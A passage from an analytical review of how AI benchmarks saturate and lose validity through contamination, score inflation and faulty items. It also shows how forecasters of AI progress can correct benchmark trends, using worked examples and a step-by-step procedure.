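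They nevertheless call age a strong predictor of saturation, based on a regression that also includes test size, citations, language, answer format and other properties. Age and test size had the most consistent effects, and the regression accounted for 88% of the variation in the index. A close fit is weaker evidence with only 60 benchmarks and so many properties, and it may not hold for other benchmarks. The effect of test size is also partly built into the index, because the same five scores give a lower value on a larger test.

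The two percentages are not enough to establish a half-life of several years, because they come from different benchmarks observed at one time. The selection rule probably also hides part of the effect of age. Developers stop reporting many benchmarks once they saturate, and a benchmark dropped early would seldom appear in five reports. If benchmarks saturated at a constant rate and 43% had saturated by age two, about 75% would have saturated by age five. The study found 54.5% among benchmarks older than five years, possibly because the sample leaves out many old benchmarks that saturated early and were dropped.

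Most other properties made little difference. Open-ended benchmarks were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. However, benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

The study's best-known claim is that hiding the test items gives no protection. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, repeats this claim in its conference slides, calling the supposed protection a busted myth. The study compares 56 public benchmarks with only 4 private ones (52 and 8 in the February preprint). Even if none of the 4 private benchmarks had been highly saturated, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time, so a simple count of saturated benchmarks could not have shown a significant benefit. Comparing the index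 values is more sensitive, but four benchmarks are still too few to rule out a useful effect. The study also does not test whether hiding items prevents inflated scores, which is the main reason to hide them.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) makes the opposite recommendation. It introduces BenchRisk, a scoring system for the ways a benchmark can mislead its users, and most benchmarks score poorly on longevity. The researchers attribute this to academic incentives to publish data, and they expect more confidentiality to help substantially. They point out that scores on ARC-AGI's private tasks improved comparatively little between 2019 and mid-2024. This is weak evidence for secrecy because models also did poorly on the public tasks. GPT-4o solved only 9% of them in 2024.

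*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the trend over time more directly. They collected scores on 158 benchmarks from reports on 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. For each benchmark, they fit a straight line to scores by date and project the average score 30 days ahead. This projection makes up only 20% of their estimate of remaining headroom because they consider it uncertain even over such a short period. They discard downward-sloping lines because these usually result from weaker models joining the list. Changes in the mix of models can just as easily make a line too steep, and a rising line could reflect inflated scores, real progress or both.

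Their measure of separation also needs care. It counts two models as different if their scores differ by more than 2% of the benchmark's observed range. On HumanEval, all pairs among four models meet this threshold, but it is only about a third of a percentage point, which is less than one of the benchmark's 164 problems.

### A difficulty band overtaken in seven weeks

Some benchmark developers set the difficulty of their questions so that current models score in a chosen range. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, report how soon such a range went out of date. One of their two benchmarks has 1,696 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan, kept from an initial 2,665 because at least one of seven open-weight models got them wrong. The seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on these questions.

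They fixed the set of models and the band on 24 August 2026. By 14 October, seven weeks later, their leaderboard had 108 models. Only 29 were inside the band, and 22 were above it. The best model scored 91.6%.

This is a fast change, but the band may never have described the leading models. All seven models used to set it had open weights, while Google's closed Gemini models took the top three places on the leaderboard. A closed model already available in August might have scored above the band on the first day. The selection method makes this likely. When Huang and colleagues repeated the selection without their strongest model, that model scored 75.4% on the resulting questions, about 21 points above the average of the others. To show that the band expired, they would need to compare models released after 24 August with the best closed models available before then.

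Huang and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's calibration lifetime, during which a stated difficulty remains accurate, from its discriminative lifetime, during which it separates models. They estimate the first at about six weeks and expect the second to be long, since scores still spread over 91 points. Most of that spread is between weak and strong models. Near the top, eight models score between 85% and 91.6%, and the difference between two of these scores has a margin of error of about 2 points. The benchmark can therefore still separate the best of the eight from the worst, but not models whose scores differ by less than that margin.

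### Why a recent review declined to give a half-life

Ulurmak and Kurban decided against estimating how quickly new benchmarks replace old ones. They describe the age trend found by Akhtar and colleagues as "suggestive rather than evidence of a benchmark-aging law". They point out that replacements such as MMLU-Pro, LiveBench and Humanity's Last Exam have different goals, so their difficulty cannot be placed on one timeless scale. In their view, showing that benchmarks now lose usefulness faster would require a definition of usefulness fixed in advance, dated score histories and estimates of uncertainty.

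Their caution is justified, but the missing data would be fairly easy to collect. Leaderboard maintainers could save the full table every month, along with the number of items and the scoring rule. Researchers could then record when each benchmark's top five models first became indistinguishable. If a benchmark still separated its top five at the end of the study, they would record it as lasting at least that long. They would also need to include benchmarks that developers had stopped reporting.

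A change in the marking rule can look like decay or progress. On 14 October, Huang and colleagues corrected how their leaderboard parsed models' answers. The correction changed 185 of the leaderboard's 215 published scores, 49 of them by more than 10 points.

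## Forecasting AI progress from scores that are losing validity

People who forecast AI progress often draw a line through a benchmark's best scores and extend it to estimate when models will reach some level. The raw trend is the right guide to when a model will score 90% on the public items, because score inflation counts towards that result. To estimate when a model will be able to solve 90% of such tasks, the forecaster has to remove the inflation first.

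Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) is a forecast of the first kind. It uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between two models' answers, and then uses that rating to predict scores on benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Even if the predicted scores are exactly right, they can mislead a reader who takes them as a measure of skill.

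### A worked forecast

Suppose that a benchmark's best scores rise like this, and that an evaluator has measured the inflation gap each year:

| Benchmark's age | Best public score | Inflation gap | Score without inflation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 years | 40% | 0 points | 40% |
| 1 year | 60% | 6 points | 54% |
| 2 years | 80% | 12 points | 68% |

The public score grows by 20 points a year and reaches 90% at 2.5 years. The corrected score grows by 14 points a year and reaches 90% at about 3.6 years. In general,

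years to threshold = (threshold − score at release) ÷ (public growth − decay rate)

The public scores can't show that 6 points a year is the right decay rate. They would lie on the same line if the rate were 0 or 12, so the forecaster has to measure the rate on fresh items or assume one. The date depends heavily on the choice:

| Decay rate | Growth without inflation | Age at which skill reaches 90% |
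| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points a year | 20 points a year | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 17 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 14 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 11 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 8 | 6.3 |

If decay is estimated at 6 points a year, plus or minus 3, the forecast date is 2.9 to 4.5 years away. The range extends 0.6 years before the central date but 1.0 year after it, because each additional point of decay removes a larger share of the remaining growth. With a margin of 6 points, the range is 2.5 to 6.3 years.

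A single good measurement narrows the forecast considerably. If the evaluator tests the two-year-old benchmark with 1,000 public and 1,000 fresh items, the 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points. Over two years, that is a margin of 2 points a year on the rate, which gives a forecast of 3.1 to 4.2 years.

This calculation assumes steady decay, but the existing measurements fit sudden steps better. If the whole 12-point gap appeared in the first year, the corrected scores would be 40%, 48% and 68%. The corrected score would then have grown by 20 points in the second year, as fast as the public score, and at that pace it would reach 90% at 3.1 years. Once the gap stops growing, the public trend has the right slope but is too high, so its forecasts are early by the gap divided by the yearly growth (12 ÷ 20 = 0.6 years).

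The choice of curve affects the forecast nearly as much as the correction does. A straight line fitted to percentage scores soon passes 100%, so many forecasters fit one to the log-odds instead. With the same three years of scores, this moves the forecast from 2.5 to 2.9 years using public scores, and from 3.6 to 4.5 years using corrected scores.

### Curves that flatten while skill still grows

Faulty items and saturation cause the opposite error. Suppose no model can pass 10% of a benchmark's tasks, and the log-odds of solving the sound ones rise by exactly 1 each year:

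| Year | Sound tasks solved | Public score | Gain in log-odds, if the forecaster assumes a 100% ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 45% | |
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 0.24 |

Progress appears to slow by more than two-thirds, even though its true pace stays constant. Converting scores to log-odds helps only if the forecaster also uses the right ceiling. Faulty tasks contributed to this kind of plateau on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026.

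MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, is a real example. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. It puts the highest honest score at about 93%, because some 6.5% of the questions contain errors. On the full test, the share of wrong answers fell from 13.6% to 9.8%, a drop of just over a quarter. If neither model got credit on the faulty questions, the error rate on the sound questions fell from 7.6% to 3.5%, a drop of more than half.

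However, MMLU was also about five years old by then, so inflation could account for part of that improvement. A benchmark's curve may be too steep in its middle years because of inflation and too flat in its last years because of the ceiling. These errors can partly cancel, so correcting only one may make a forecast less accurate than correcting neither.

### Levels, lags and dates

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple way to think about which conclusions are at risk. In their model, a public score is the sum of three parts:

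score = true quality + systematic bias + noise ÷ validity

Scores become noisier as a benchmark loses validity. Score inflation is a form of bias, which is usually worse than noise for a forecast because averaging over many models reduces noise but doesn't remove any bias the models share. If that bias grows over time, it appears as progress in the trend line.

Estimates of absolute performance are affected most directly because they include the whole gap. In the worked example, a statement such as "models can now do 80% of these tasks" is wrong by 12 points. Forecast dates for reaching a threshold are wrong by the amounts in the table above, and the error is larger for thresholds further ahead.

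Estimates of how far one developer trails another are even more fragile. Suppose developer A's model scores 80% and developer B's scores 74%. At 20 points a year, B seems to be about four months behind. But if A's score includes 12 points of inflation and B's includes 2, the corrected scores are 68% and 72%. B is then ahead by about three months, at the corrected growth rate of 14 points a year. Equal inflation in both scores would not have changed their order, so a forecaster comparing developers needs to estimate inflation separately for each.

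Growth rates estimated from benchmark scores are more accurate when the scores are inflated by a stable amount. A benchmark that always scores models 10 points too high still shows how fast they improve, at least until scores get near the maximum.

### When rankings survive

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), and has studied why they drove progress anyway. Part of the reason may be that a benchmark can misjudge how well every model performs and still rank them correctly. The twin of ImageNet supports this, since every model scored lower on it but the ranking hardly changed. Researchers who kept the models that scored higher on the old images were therefore mostly choosing better ones. Xiao and Cheng likewise concluded from their audit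 of language models that contamination rarely reorders leaderboards.

Two models keep their order as long as the difference in their score inflation is smaller than the difference in their true skill. Scores across a whole leaderboard may range from 20% to 90%, so inflation differences of 5 or 10 points swap only close neighbours, and the overall ranking looks stable. Differences in skill are much smaller at the top. In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) found only 1.3 points between the first and fifth scores on SWE-bench Verified. Even small differences in contamination, tuning or test setup could reorder those five models.

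Several rankings changed when researchers corrected for contamination or lax tests. ERNIE fell from first to last of four base models, Claude Opus from second to ninth on forecasting questions, and the leading agent on SWE-bench Verified from first to fifth. Small samples, stricter grading or an overly harsh adjustment could explain some of these changes. Even so, the evidence suggests that an old benchmark can still separate strong models from weak ones but can't reliably show which of the leading models is best.

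### Giving every model the same training

Hardt's own research shows that even large differences in rank can mislead. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied benchmark-specific tuning, which they call training on the test task. They consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and propose correcting for it by giving every model the same task-specific training before the test.

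They tested 56 open base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. From late 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that bring training closer to the tests, such as adding question-and-answer data to the main training text or choosing the mix of data by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers therefore split the models at November 2023 and fitted this equation:

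accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ × *N*

*C* is the amount of computation used in the main training, and *c* is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is newer models' lead over older ones trained with the same amount of computation.

They then trained all the models further on the same task data and fitted the equation again. The data consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

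| Comparison | Difference before equal training | Difference after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with and without task training, MMLU | 8.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Older models with and without task training, GSM8K | 22.3 points | 0.6 points |

The last two rows check the method. The researchers deliberately gave some of the older models task training, which produced a lead much like that of the newer models. Training all the models on the task data then removed that lead.

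Even after so much extra training, scores still rose closely with computation, so real differences between weak and strong models remained.

The researchers also present evidence that the newer models' lead on MMLU came from skill with the multiple-choice format rather than memorised questions. When they removed the answer options and checked which answer each model assigned the highest probability, the lead shrank to 0.8 points. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no lead when tested this way, but they led by 12.0 and 11.4 points on the same questions in multiple-choice form. A model that had memorised the answers should have done better in both formats. A twin set would probably miss most of this kind of inflation, because its new questions would be multiple choice too.

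The correction changes the past trend that a forecaster would extrapolate. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models clearly outperformed Llama 2 for the same computation, and the Pythia models did no better than chance on MMLU. After it, all three families followed similar trends. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how far models released after November 2023 raised the best accuracy available for a given amount of computation. The correction reduced that improvement to between a sixth and a fifth of its original size.

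A forecaster can't simply divide a leaderboard's trend by six, because the figure measures progress per unit of computation, and developers also increased the amount of computation. The figure also covers open base models up to about 2024, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning for reasoning. And users benefit from a model that can answer such questions without extra preparation. The correction shows how much of the gain any older model could have achieved with a little extra preparation, which matters when predicting performance on tasks that nobody has yet trained for.

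Equal training also makes small models more useful for forecasting. On MMLU, models normally score near chance until their training reaches about 10²² arithmetic operations, so smaller models' scores can't be used to estimate the trend. After equal training on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise above chance at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A linear fit of accuracy against the logarithm of training computation then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%.

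The method requires enough data for the task and access to the model's weights, or at least to a service that lets outsiders fine-tune it. It corrects for practice at the task but not for leaked test items. A model that has memorised the answers could keep its advantage after the extra training, so the evaluator still needs fresh items.

### Scales that join many benchmarks

Most benchmarks saturate too soon to show a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The equation has the same form as the one MathArena uses for individual questions, but applies to a benchmark's average score:

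score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope, α. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The fit finds the values that best reproduce all the scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they have no benchmarks in common. The scale's zero is the difficulty of WinoGrande, and the fit includes only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

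On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that linear trend gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028.

A single decaying benchmark does little damage. Later models score higher on it than their other results would predict, and the fit mostly attributes the excess to that benchmark. But when many benchmarks decay together, their inflated scores agree, and the fit attributes the excess to the models' capabilities. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and got growth rates between 0.43 and 0.64, which shows that no small group of tests drives the result. This check can't detect inflation that most of the tests share.

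Replacing old benchmarks with new ones doesn't solve the problem either, because the new ones get their place on the scale from the old ones. Suppose three successive models take two tests, each with a slope of 1. Both tests are fresh at release and inflated a year later:

| Model | Test A | Test B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 50% | Not tested |
| Second | 73% (65% without inflation) | 50% |
| Third | Not tested | 73% (65% without inflation) |

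In log-odds, going from 50% to 73% is a gain of 1, and going from 50% to 65% is about 0.6. The scale therefore puts the third model 2 units above the first, when the true distance is about 1.2. The inflation from each test carries over to the next, which later adds its own.

Running old models on the new tests exposes the error, as it does with leaked questions in a live benchmark. The inflated scale predicts a score of 27% for the first model on test B, but the model would actually score about 35%.

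Ho and colleagues also tested directly for benchmark-specific tuning. They split benchmarks from 2024 onward into those on which a leading developer had reported a score and those on which none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported group, but random groupings often gave differences as large, and the average p-value was 0.22. Ho and colleagues treat this as a small effect that may not exist. At 0.55 units a year, the difference equals about a fifth of a year of progress. That is small for a long-run trend but large for comparing developers, because the top ten models were all within about 0.2 units of one another. The test would miss tuning that raises scores on both groups, such as practice with a common format.

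Small errors in capability scores become large when forecasters convert the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. In the researchers' formula, each 0.12-unit increase in capability multiplies the time horizon by about 1.56. They forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. If scores at that date were 0.12 units too high, correcting them would reduce the forecast from 17 weeks to 11. The published interval does not account for such inflation.

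### Progress that seems to speed up

On a joined scale, an acceleration in decay looks the same as an acceleration in progress. Epoch AI, which maintains a public version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, reports that the best score began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. It also points to a similar but smaller acceleration later that year in the time horizons measured by METR, a testing organisation. Epoch AI estimates growth since the first reasoning models at 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't use extended reasoning.

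The agreement between the two measures is some evidence that the acceleration was real. But they are not fully independent, because both rely largely on tasks with answers that software can check. Developers use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI itself cautions that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. The method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, when Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data that had none.

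Pretraining loss gives a partial check. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word fragment in a text, and its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the fragment that actually follows. Developers can measure this loss on private text, which removes the risk that copies spread across the web. OpenAI did this with a fixed sample of its own code, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the probability the model gives to each correct fragment now rises by about 17% a year instead of 2%.

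So the loss is evidence of rapid recent progress that doesn't rely on any public benchmark. It provides little evidence about the earlier acceleration in 2024, because reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that the loss measures, and because a fitted line with only one bend could miss a smaller bend in 2024. Private code also has its own style, so a later model trained on more of OpenAI's other code might predict the sample better without improving as much elsewhere.

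Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI's figures by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on development. Anthropic also keeps its own version of the Epoch index, which, according to the notes *Epoch AI*, draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Using internal tests should slow decay from public copies, but few scores link these tests to the public ones, so outsiders can't compare the results with Epoch AI's.

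### Predicting one benchmark from another

A forecaster might hope to replace a worn-out benchmark's trend with a prediction from a healthier one. Amin tested how well this works for SWE-bench Verified and the science test GPQA Diamond, using scores that 34 models from 10 developers had received by March 2026. Most of the scores came from the developers themselves. The best-fitting line was

GPQA Diamond score = 0.513 × SWE-bench Verified score + 46.4

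The correlation between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores was 0.72, so one score accounts for about half the variation in the other. The 95% prediction interval is plus or minus 16.2 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which gives a predicted GPQA Diamond score of 88%, with a range from 72% to more than 100%. The model scored 91.3%, but nearly any plausible score would have fallen within that range. The same is true of the five later releases that Amin counts as successful predictions.

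The relationship also differs between developers. Each additional point on SWE-bench Verified was associated with 1.15 more points on GPQA Diamond for Google's models but 0.23 for DeepSeek's, though both estimates are based on few models. When Amin predicted each developer's scores from the other developers' models, the average error was 9.2 points.

This kind of prediction is therefore too imprecise to reveal typical inflation, and a model with a 12-point gap on one of the tests would not stand out. Inflation can also make the relationship look stronger, because a developer that tunes for one well-known benchmark may tune for the other too.

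### A procedure for forecasters

1. **State what the forecast is about.** Keep the inflation in if the target is a public score, and take it out if the target is skill.
2. **Find the ceiling.** Estimate the share of faulty items from an audit, and treat scores close to the resulting ceiling as saying only that the model is at least that good.
3. **Weight the items.** Esposito and Zhang's model gives an item most weight when its difficulty is close to the best models' ability, and reduces that weight by the item's exposure. An item of the right difficulty from after every model's cutoff would get a weight of 1, one with an estimated exposure of 50% would get 0.5, and one that every model solves would get almost none.
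4. **Add a decay term.** Estimate it from fresh items, on a test that is not close to saturation, and separately for each developer if possible. Where there are no measurements, use a range that includes zero, and try sudden steps as well as steady growth.
5. **Fit all the parts together.** With skill and inflation in log-odds, the curve is: public score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(skill + inflation). The floor is the score from guessing.
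6. **Report a range of dates.** Include the uncertainty in the decay rate, the ceiling and the shape of the curve.
7. **Check the forecast on fresh tasks.** Write down the expected score before running the test.

Weighting makes scores less precise because fewer items count. If only 150 of 1,000 items are both new and hard enough, the margin of error for a score near 50% grows from 3 to 8 percentage points. The weighted test also changes from year to year, so the forecaster should run some of the same models on each version to link the scores.

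A corrected forecast can also underestimate progress. The trend that Ho and colleagues fitted to data up to September 2024 was slightly too low for the following year, because reasoning models arrived just then. If the best models beat the corrected forecast on fresh tasks, the forecaster has either assumed too much decay or missed a real acceleration. The evaluator can tell which by running the older models on the same tasks. If they also do better than their corrected scores implied, the decay term was too large, but if only the new models do better, progress has sped up.
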